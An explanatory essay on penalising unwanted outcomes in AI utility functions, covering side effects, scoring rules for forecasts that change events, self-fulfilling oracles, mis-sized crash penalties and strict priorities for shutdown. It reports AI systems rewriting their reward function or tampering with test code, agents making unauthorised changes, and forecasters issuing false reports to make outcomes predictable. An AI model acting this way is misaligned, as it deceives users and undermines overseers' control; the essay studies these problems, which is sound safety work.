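# Penalising unwanted outcomes in an AI's utility function, and why this may not cure the side effects of prediction

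## What a penalty term is and what it is meant to fix

A penalty term is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's utility or reward whenever an outcome they dislike occurs. The main objective stays the same. Designers might consider a penalty term for a system that is scored on how accurately it predicts the world. People act on the system's forecasts, so it can sometimes score better by changing the world than by describing it. If one of those changes does harm, the obvious fix is to penalise that change. Whether this fixes the underlying problem depends on how the penalty affects the system's choices.

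### Agents, utility and side effects

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box across a living room. It can walk straight across, where a vase stands in its way, or go around the sofa, which takes longer. The robot is an agent, which the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes as something that selects actions given an objective and its current observations.

Its objective takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Say the designers give 10 to a quick delivery and 9 to a slow one. Since the robot cannot be certain which outcome an action will bring, it compares averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

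EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the act with the highest total.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5. Leaving it means being wet, worth 0, if it rains, and dry and unencumbered, worth 10, if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A penalty works by lowering some of the utilities enough that a different act has the highest expected utility.

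The probabilities come from the agent's world model, the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own outputs. Researchers do not agree on a definition of a world model, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges at the outset. The paper does hold that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes when the agent intervenes in it, as well as which observations tend to go together. This matters for penalties because the robot's model has to predict both that a vase will fall if something hits it and that the robot's own box will hit the vase on the straight path.

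Destroying the vase would be a side effect, meaning a change in the world that the designers did not intend and the robot's utility function does not mention. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists side effects as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly places no value on everything else, so an agent pursuing it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the world may already be arranged as people want and disturbances tend to move it away from that arrangement.

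Amodei and colleagues noted that a designer who foresees a robot knocking over a vase can give it a negative reward for doing so. But they added that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer who wrote a penalty for each possible disruption might never finish. They thought the danger was greatest for systems that control things directly, and that systems which only give people recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm. That judgement may not hold for a forecaster whose forecasts alter events.

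Mundane side effects are easy to find in recent AI systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. These changes occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A check on task completion alone would have passed all of those successful runs. Many of the cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting, but 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks also contained an unauthorised change. The benchmark doesn't measure damage, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

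Its scoring method also avoids the need for an endless list of forbidden changes. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had allowed and counted everything else as a violation. They could do this because only a few kinds of change are possible in a simulated office. In a living room, the permitted changes would be about as hard to list as the forbidden ones.

### The penalised objective

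With one unwanted event in view, the designers can replace the original utility function by

U′ = U − λ·1[E]

Here U is the original function, which rates deliveries. E is the event the designers want to prevent, in this case the vase breaking. The symbol 1[E] equals 1 if E occurs and 0 if it does not. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much utility the agent loses when E occurs. The agent now maximises U′. This is a targeted penalty, since it applies to a named event. It needs a test, called the penalty predicate, to decide whether something counts as E. For the vase, a camera check for broken china might be enough.

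The average value of 1[E] is simply the probability of E, so the expected utility of an act becomes

EU′(A) = EU(A) − λ·P_A(E)

Suppose the robot's world model gives the vase an 80% chance of breaking if the robot takes the straight path and a 5% chance if it goes round the sofa.

| Route | Chance that the vase breaks | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.80 | 10 | 9.20 | 6.00 |
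| Round the sofa | 0.05 | 9 | 8.95 | 8.75 |

Without a penalty, the robot goes straight across. With λ = 1 it still does, although the advantage of the direct route shrinks from 1 to 0.25. With λ = 5 it goes round the sofa.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, uses the same device in a thought experiment about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers notice that it is planning to give people heroin, so they edit its utility function to subtract 100 units for any event in the category "the AI administers heroin to humans". In the notation above, λ is 100 and the category is the penalty predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves an agent's choices unchanged. A penalty is therefore large or small only relative to the other utilities the function assigns.

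P_A(E) is the probability that the agent's world model assigns to E, which may differ from the real probability. If the robot's model leaves out how far the box sticks out in front, it may put the chance of a collision near zero, and then even an enormous λ produces almost no penalty. Similarly, a forecasting system whose model omits the effects of its own forecasts would not plan to exploit those effects, but a penalty on them would not help it avoid them either.

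### Constraints and impact measures

A hard constraint rules out an option, whereas a penalty only lowers its score. The designers might tell the robot to deliver the box as fast as it can, subject to a chance of at most 10% that the vase breaks. The straight path is then ruled out, however much time it saves. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this contrast for the training of neural networks. A constraint sets a level that a solution must meet, while a fixed penalty sets only how much the unwanted outcome counts against other goals. The paper's example is a language model that must give no unsafe answers. Under a penalty, training may settle on a model that gives a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade-off. A developer can also relax the requirement by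 lowering the penalty's weight, which looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the permitted level in a constraint is a visible change to the specification.

Ramirez and colleagues regard a penalty as a better tool than a constraint for a soft preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold. If the robot's designers demand a zero chance of breakage, for example, it can take neither route, because even the detour carries a 5% chance, and the box stays where it is. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes a related point with a vase and an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a general ban on irreversible acts would prevent the omelette as well as the broken vase. A penalty of the right size would outweigh the few seconds the robot saves by walking into the vase, but not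 the value of the omelette.

An impact measure penalises change in general rather than a named event. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) write the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R measures how much the agent has changed the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight, as λ did before. They proposed it as an alternative to goals that need a new clause for every danger, starting with "don't kill anyone" and getting longer as the AI becomes more powerful.

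### Penalties in training

So far the penalty has been part of the function the robot uses to compare routes. Designers of a learning system can instead put it in the reward, the score the system receives during training, where it works differently. If the robot tries a route and breaks a vase, the training program records a score of, say, −5. The learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's neural network so that the robot becomes less likely to repeat those actions in similar situations. These adjustments remain after training ends, even if nothing computes the reward any more.

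Those habits may not include protecting vases. The network could have learned to keep vases intact, to avoid tall objects, or just to turn left at the sofa, and all three earn the same reward in the training room. In a house where the vase stands to the left of the sofa, a robot that had only learned to turn left would break it.

Alex Turner makes the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. Turner argues that a utility function expresses how good outcomes are, while reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward reinforces recognising rubbish and picking it up, but need not make the robot pursue reward. Selecting systems for high reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in training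 is always the only red object in sight, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. Turner later restricted the essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust behaviour directly without planning through a learned model, but the distinction between a score and a goal does not depend on that restriction.

People disagree about how far trained systems pursue their reward. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude into rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. A reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do aim, weakly, at something close to reward. In the reader's view, they try to "solve the task" by whatever means will count, including tampering with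 the code that tests their work. Turner now thinks systems are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before their training by reward begins. The experiment tested one drastic act, so it provides little evidence about milder motives. Turner also concedes that nobody can reliably test why a system acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

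A designer can therefore expect different things from a penalty used in planning and one used in training. A planning agent includes λ·1[E] in every comparison it makes, even in situations nobody foresaw, within the limits of what its world model can predict and the predicate can detect. In training, the penalty affects the system only through the occasions when it was applied, so an event that never happened in training was never penalised. If a trained robot leaves vases alone, that does not establish that keeping them intact is one of its goals.

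### Cost and reason

Even in the planning agent, where the penalty works most directly, U′ still contains U unchanged. The straight path still offers a quick delivery worth 10, and the robot takes the detour because doing so gives up little of that value. If someone piles furniture beside the sofa, so that a delivery by the detour is worth only 5, the penalised values become 6 for the straight path and 4.75 for the detour. The robot then takes the straight path and walks into the vase, even though the penalty has not changed.

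The designers could have changed U to score the robot only on whether the box arrives, ignoring how long it takes. The robot would then gain nothing by breaking the vase, so any positive λ would send it round the sofa, wherever the furniture stood, as long as it could still get through.

If a system is scored on how accurately it predicts, its designers can penalise one harmful way in which its forecasts change the world, but the score will still reward changes that make the world easier to predict. The central question is whether the penalty removes the system's incentive to cause the unwanted result or only lowers the score it gets for doing so.

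## How a system scored on its predictions can come to change the world

If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, some depositors will withdraw their money, which will make the bank more likely to fail. The report is a performative prediction, meaning one that affects the outcome it predicts. The effect can also make the prediction less accurate. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road may lead so many drivers to take other routes that the road stays clear.

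In AI research, an oracle is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. Some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer kind of AI, since an oracle has no robot arm that could break a vase. But people act on its answers, and the usual ways of scoring accuracy can reward it for the changes those answers cause.

### Why the score favours a predictable world

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p that a bank run will happen, and the designers score the report by squared error. The forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't, so it minimises its expected loss by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 70%, for example, a report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, against 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

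A scoring rule is proper if a predictor can always get its best expected score by reporting what it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models.

This guarantee holds only if the report has no effect on the outcome. McCarthy listed that condition among his assumptions in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. To see what happens without it, write q for the real probability of a run. The expected loss is then

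q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures inaccuracy and is zero when the report matches the real probability. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It peaks at 0.25 when q is one half and falls to zero as the run becomes certain to happen or certain not to. If the report cannot change q, the forecaster can lower its loss only by being more accurate, but if the report does change q, the forecaster can also lower its loss by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

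Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that a report of p makes the real probability of a run

q = 0.25 + 0.6p

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 25% if the system forecasts no risk, and each ten percentage points added to the forecast frighten enough depositors to raise the real risk by six points. Only a forecast of 62.5% is still accurate after people react to it, because 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.625. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

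| Report p | Real risk q | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.150 |

The honest report has an expected loss of 0.234, compared with 0.150 for the false report that a run is certain. A forecaster that knows how depositors react and minimises its expected loss will therefore report that a run is certain. This raises the real risk of a run from 62.5% to 85%.

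The score does not favour bank runs as such. If the depositors were calmer, so that q = 0.15 + 0.6p, the fixed point would be 0.375 and the best-scoring report would be that a run is impossible. That report would also be false, but it would cut the real risk to 15%. The forecaster gains from whichever extreme is easier to reach, which may not be the one the designers prefer.

### How far a different scoring rule can help

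Squared error is only one scoring rule, so the designers might look for a better one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) investigates this option. It describes the forecaster's influence by a function f, which maps each report to the probabilities that result from it. The forecaster knows f, but the people who set the score do not. A fixed point is a report that matches the probabilities it produces. The paper treats fixed points as the standard of honesty because readers can rely on a forecast that remains accurate after they have read it. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

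Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, some patterns of influence make a dishonest report score higher than the only fixed point. If the pattern of influence, f, is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class of functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

The bank-run example shows why. Suppose the forecaster raises its report slightly above the fixed point, from 0.625 to 0.635. The real risk rises by 0.006, so the report is wrong by 0.004, and squaring that gives a penalty of only 0.000016. The unpredictability falls by about 0.0015, nearly a hundred times as much. Near a fixed point, a small dishonesty therefore incurs very little penalty, while the gain from making the world more predictable is proportional to the change. The two balance only by coincidence,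 for instance when the fixed point is exactly one half.

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For squared error and two outcomes, the paper's bound implies that if changing the report shifts the real probability by at most α times as much, the best-scoring report can be wrong by at most α/2. A forecaster with α = 0.1 would be off by at most five percentage points. With α = 0.3 and the same fixed point of 0.625, the bank-run forecaster would report 0.72 when the real risk was 0.65, a much smaller exaggeration than with α = 0.6.

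The researchers also simulated 1,000 random linear patterns of influence over five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers, and 0.15 from the fixed point. These simulations show that large errors can occur without a contrived example, but they don't measure how strongly real forecasts affect events.

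Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for an event with two outcomes, designers who know an upper limit on the prediction's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as they like to the probability it produces. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule with this degree of accuracy has such an imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where accuracy is highly rewarded.

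With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Whatever proper scoring rule the designers use, some patterns of influence leave an error that they cannot remove. When the influence is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to the influence's strength. Most questions people would want to ask an oracle have more than two possible answers.

An honest report can also be harmful. The paper's own bank-run example uses a more complicated f with three fixed points, at risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be accurate if published. Under squared error their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster limited to honest reports would be indifferent between forecasting a 10% risk of a run and a 90% risk. The special rules for two outcomes do not help, because they always favour either the lowest or the highest fixed point.

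*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers adding a penalty. In one of its models, the real probability starts at some value and moves part of the way towards the forecast. An auditor then imposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the original probability. Chan proves that, however large the penalty, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the original probability the best report unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The bank run fits this model, with an original probability of 0.625. If the penalty for forecasting p is c(p − 0.625)², the best report is 0.72 when c = 1 and 0.63 when c = 10, so the penalty reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it.

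Chan's alternative is to pay a fixed amount for any forecast and keep the charge. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from a false report. But the auditor must be able to tell when a forecast differs from the original probability, and that probability is often what people wanted the forecaster to find out. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

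Sometimes no accurate forecast is possible. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified example, distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many cases. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

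The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each response, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay true whatever the officials decide. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision, and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when fixing the response stops the forecast from influencing the outcome.

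A correct forecast may not get the best score. In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The actions could be two medical treatments, where A cures half of patients and B cures a quarter. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctor uses A, and the expected squared-error loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for A and correctly reports 25% for B, the doctor uses B and fewer patients recover, but the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because B's results are easier to predict. Since nobody receives A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false, and the forecaster's record on B is accurate.

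Changing to another ordinary scoring rule doesn't solve this. Boeken and colleagues show that when designers cannot restrict how people respond to forecasts, the only such rule that always makes a correct forecast the best one is a rule that gives every forecast the same score. Their proof uses a decision maker who responds to correct forecasts by choosing the action that is harder to predict. They also offer two solutions, both of which require more than a forecast and a single outcome.

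One remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the treatment example, suppose the forecaster earns 1 point for each cure, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). An honest report now earns 0.65 on average, and the false one earns 0.41. The designers must know that the doctor will follow the forecasts, and must keep the accuracy bonus smaller than the gap between the treatments' expected values. They must also specify what counts as a good result. This makes an oracle less attractive, because its designers hoped to get useful answers without writing down what they value.

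The alternative is to remove the unpredictability from the score. Suppose a forecaster gives the same report p to n similar banks, whose fates are independent once the report is out, and a share s of them suffer runs. The designers can calculate the loss as

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (p − q)², which measures only the inaccuracy. In the bank-run example, the expected loss would be (0.4p − 0.25)², which is lowest at the honest report of 0.625. The forecaster would gain nothing from a more predictable world. However, the method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it cannot be used for a single event such as a national election. If several fixed points exist, the method gives them all the same expected loss, and something else will determine which one the forecaster reports.

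### Agents that act to reduce uncertainty

A system that can act has more ways to make the world predictable than one that only reports. A household robot scored on how well it predicts its camera images could turn the camera towards a blank wall.

Designers can also create this incentive by adding a penalty. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers an AI system that runs a car factory and is rewarded for each car it builds. The designers might reduce the reward when the system's estimate of future production has too large a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. This penalty usefully encourages the system to gather information and discourages gambles that raise average production but make actual production erratic.

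But Holtman points out that it also gives the system a reason to pressure the people around it to become more predictable, if their actions affect the factory. Road designers already use signs and layouts to make drivers behave more predictably, so some pressure is acceptable. Holtman worries that an AI system might apply so much that people lose freedom or dignity. The proposed design includes a terminal that people could then use to change the penalty, and it is meant to prevent the system from putting the same pressure on how they use the terminal. Holtman derives this behaviour from the design and did not observe it in a working system.

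The bank-run forecaster has a similar incentive without any added penalty. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the square of the standard deviation is q(1 − q), which also appears in the squared-error loss. Scoring by squared error therefore already penalises uncertainty, whether or not the designers intended it to.

### Do trained predictors have this incentive?

The forecasters in these theorems choose the report with the best expected score and know how their reports will affect events, but a trained AI system might do neither. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* started a debate about this among AI safety researchers. In the story, an intern worries that a powerful prediction machine will somehow have to choose between several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like past observations, and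 might never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction. Demski later said he was very uncertain and would not confidently defend any character's view.

One reason to doubt the incentive is that most predictive training uses past data. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that learned by guessing the next word of existing texts. That word had already been written, probably years before, so the model's guess could not change it. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to influence the word, unless it could somehow tamper with the computer that stored the answer.

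That protection disappears if people act on the guesses and the results return as training data. The essay describes a system that learns to predict share prices while traders secretly watch its expectations. When it expects a price to rise, the traders buy, which pushes the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting on falls. Its forecasts of rises usually come true and its forecasts of falls often don't, so it gradually learns to stop forecasting falls. It drifts towards self-fulfilling prophecies, although it has never tried to affect the market. The essay suggests telling the system what the traders did, so that it can learn why the price rose.

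This drift is different from a preference for predictable outcomes. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would choose whichever fixed point gave it the best score, but its author later withdrew the argument in an added note. Suppose a model gives future A a probability of 70% and future B 30%, and its predictions cause A and B to occur in those proportions. Training pushes the model to match those proportions, which it already does, so it isn't pushed to increase B's share even if B is easier to predict in detail. The author still expects such a model to favour futures that are simple for it to learn, but not to search for the one with the best score.

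In the bank-run example, ordinary supervised learning moves the forecast a little towards the observed outcome, without accounting for how the forecast changed q. The average adjustment is proportional to q − p, so it reaches zero at the fixed point of 0.625. Repeated retraining leads to the same point. If the designers start with a report of 0.25 and use the resulting risk as the next report each time, the forecasts go 0.25, 0.40, 0.49, 0.54, approaching 0.625. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind reach fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, which one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point.

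In training by reward, the system instead tries various reports and shifts towards those that earn better scores, and each score includes the report's effect on depositors. In the example, the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.1p − 0.2p², which rises until p reaches 0.25 and then falls. A system that starts above 0.25 and improves its score in small steps will end up reporting that a run is certain. If it starts below 0.25, it will end up reporting no risk, and may stay there although the other extreme would score better.

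Supervised training on past data is not necessarily safe. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay by Rubi and Johannes, points out that such data contains no cases where the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Training therefore cannot distinguish between an oracle that ignores the consequences of its predictions and one that takes them into account. Both would get the same training score, but they might behave very differently once people acted on their answers. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all consequences would be ideal for safety. However, they consider it unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to make it more likely. They do find it plausible that many training methods produce an oracle that treats each prediction in isolation, without trying to make later questions easier.

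John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, was more optimistic. He argued that a predictor's world model might contain a machine that makes predictions, but the predictor need not treat that machine as special or identify it as itself. Such a predictor would have no particular reason to choose outputs for their effects. He also argued that it could not take its own answer into account while still working it out.

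In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training tends to favour simple models. A predictor that has to model its own behaviour would be simpler if it reused its prediction machinery to do so, and he thought this would lead it to identify with the machine in its world model. Maxwell answered that a system can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognising them as its own. Lukas Finnveden thought the outcome depended on the training data. If a model's predictions affect the data it has to match, training should favour models that find self-fulfilling predictions. He agreed that a model trained on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way.

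Demski added a case in which self-fulfilling predictions arise without anyone searching for them. A person often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. Together they reach a highly predictable routine, even if the machine has no concept of itself.

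The argument about self-awareness matters most for a system that plans its answers. Maxwell's predictor would not plan to cause a bank run, but its developers could still accidentally select a predictor that causes one. Suppose a company trains two forecasters on old records, then tries each on a large group of similar banks. One reports a 62.5% risk of a run, and the other, through a quirk of its training, always reports that a run is certain. If depositors react as in the example, the second forecaster has the lower average loss, 0.150 against 0.234, and the company keeps it. To avoid this, the company would need consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions.

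## How large a penalty must be

A finite penalty puts a price on the unwanted outcome. Suppose act A has a higher expected utility than act B before the penalty, but is more likely to cause the outcome E. The agent will choose B only if

λ × (P_A(E) − P_B(E)) > EU(A) − EU(B)

The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed the gain divided by the added probability of E. If A gains 10 units and adds a one-in-ten chance of E, λ must be above 100. If the added chance is only one in a thousand, λ must be above 10,000. When the gain exceeds the expected penalty, the agent takes the risk.

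### A weight that works today can fail tomorrow

An agent that runs a chemical factory might have three ways to handle an order. Rushing it is worth 60 but has a 10% chance of causing a leak. Working carefully is worth 50 and has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak. Declining the order is worth 0 and carries no risk.

| Plan | Value | Chance of a leak | λ = 50 | λ = 200 | λ = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
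| Rush | 60 | 10% | 55 | 40 | −5,940 |
| Work carefully | 50 | 0.1% | 49.95 | 49.8 | −10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rushing gains 10 units over careful work and adds 9.9 percentage points of risk, so the penalty λ must exceed 10/0.099, or about 101, to deter it. Careful work beats declining only if 0.001λ is less than 50, so λ must be below 50,000. Between those limits the agent works carefully.

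Designers who tried λ = 200, which is within that range, would see the agent behave well on every order. Suppose the agent then finds a faster way to rush, worth 80 with the same 10% risk. The lower limit on λ rises to 30/0.099, or about 303. At λ = 200 the new plan scores 60 against 49.8 for careful work, so the agent takes it. Tests on the old plans would not have revealed this problem, and it will happen more often the better an agent is at finding valuable plans.

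The designers could leave a margin by setting λ at 40,000. The agent would then rush only if rushing were worth more than 4,010. But if the risk of careful work rose from 0.1% to 0.13%, perhaps because a valve had aged, the agent would decline every order.

Sometimes no weight makes the agent choose the desired plan. If rushing were worth 6,000, the agent would rush at any λ below 60,000 and decline at any λ above it. It would never work carefully, even though that is the only one of the three plans that fills the order with a low risk. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple one-variable problem, where every fixed weight leads either to a solution that breaks the requirement or to one that gives up far more performance than meeting it requires. They argue that training neural networks can fail in the same way.

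The bank-run forecaster has the same problem. Its report p made the real risk of a run 0.25 + 0.6p, and it scored best by reporting that a run was certain. Suppose the designers add λ to its loss whenever a run happens. The forecaster still reports that a run is certain if λ is below one sixth, but above that it reports no risk at all, when the real risk is 25%. The larger penalty therefore cuts the real risk from 85% to 25%, but no value of λ makes the honest report of 62.5% score best.

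### What researchers charged for a car crash

Designers often choose these penalties without working out what they imply. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked this out for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on training simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked.

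People would presumably rather leave a car parked than start a trip that is certain to end in a crash. Yet seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. One of these, from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, was used to train a car to drive through a roundabout. Knox and colleagues estimate that the car would earn about 612 points for driving half the route and lose only 10 for the collision, while a parked car would lose 50 for wasting time. The collision penalty would have to exceed about 660 points just to make the crash score worse than staying parked.

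For the remaining two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. By their formulas, one function gave about −31 for a successful trip, −2,342 for a crash and −120 for staying parked. Driving therefore scored better as long as there were more than about 25 successful trips for every crash. Each trip was 40 metres long, so the break-even rate was one crash per 1.02 kilometres. For the other function, it was one crash per 110 metres.

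The stricter of these limits, 1.02 kilometres, would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough, because it relies on assumed speeds and route lengths and on a single multiplier for the effect of alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the seven reward functions that favoured crashing came from a racing game, where nobody gets hurt. The figures show the crash rate above which the reward would favour leaving the car parked. They don't predict how often the trained cars would crash, since every crash still reduced their reward in most of these schemes.

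The low penalties had a practical reason. The eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had all adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A beginner crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it to stay still. In the factory, an agent whose most careful plan still had a 10% risk of a leak would decline orders once λ passed 500. With a risk of 0.1%, it would keep working until λ reached 50,000. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers first decide what risk people would accept, then start training with a lighter penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

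They also suggest measuring everything in money, which would make λ a literal price. Governments already do this for some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it derives from the value of small reductions in the risk of death.

Later work has not settled on a better method. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers still set collision penalties by hand, and that none of the safety standards it examined defined safety in a form they could use in a reward. Some researchers make the penalty grow with the speed of the collision, which gives them a reason to penalise some crashes more than others. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 points for arriving, and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15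 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. That system also has other safeguards, so we can't work out from these numbers alone what crash rate it would accept.

### Infinite penalties and strict priorities

If any finite penalty can turn out too small, designers might try an infinite one. In the factory, rushing and careful work would then both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent would decline every order. If the idle factory could also leak, all three plans would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent would have no basis for choosing among them.

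Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, encounter this difficulty with an AI system that should shut down when told to. They give it a bonus for obeying, which works like a penalty for disobeying. If the system could finish more tasks by ignoring the instruction, the bonus would have to be worth more than all those tasks combined. The number of tasks has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus does not work either, because infinity plus the value of one task cannot be compared with infinity plus the value of another.

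Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict priority, or lexicographic utility. The system first compares its options on obedience alone, and considers the value of the tasks only to break a tie. This suits a shutdown instruction, because the system can usually tell whether it is obeying, and engineers can prepare for what happens when it stops. They acknowledge that "do not kill" would be harder to handle. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put this rule first might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee.

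Under a strict priority, the second objective matters only when plans tie on the first, and ties are rare when plans carry risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that even an infinitesimal improvement in the first objective outweighs a large improvement in the second. Suppose every plan in the factory, including declining the order, carries some risk of a leak. A plan worth 1 with a 0.0999% risk would then beat careful work worth 50 with a 0.1% risk. The value of the order would almost never matter, and the choice would depend on differences in probability far too small for any world model to estimate reliably.

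Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that strict priorities in moral rules become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once risk is involved. A rule against causing leaks that applied only when a leak was certain would hardly ever apply, while a rule against any risk of a leak would forbid almost everything. A rule that allowed risks up to a threshold would have odd results. With a threshold of 1%, the agent could do either of two things that each carry a 0.6% risk, but not both.

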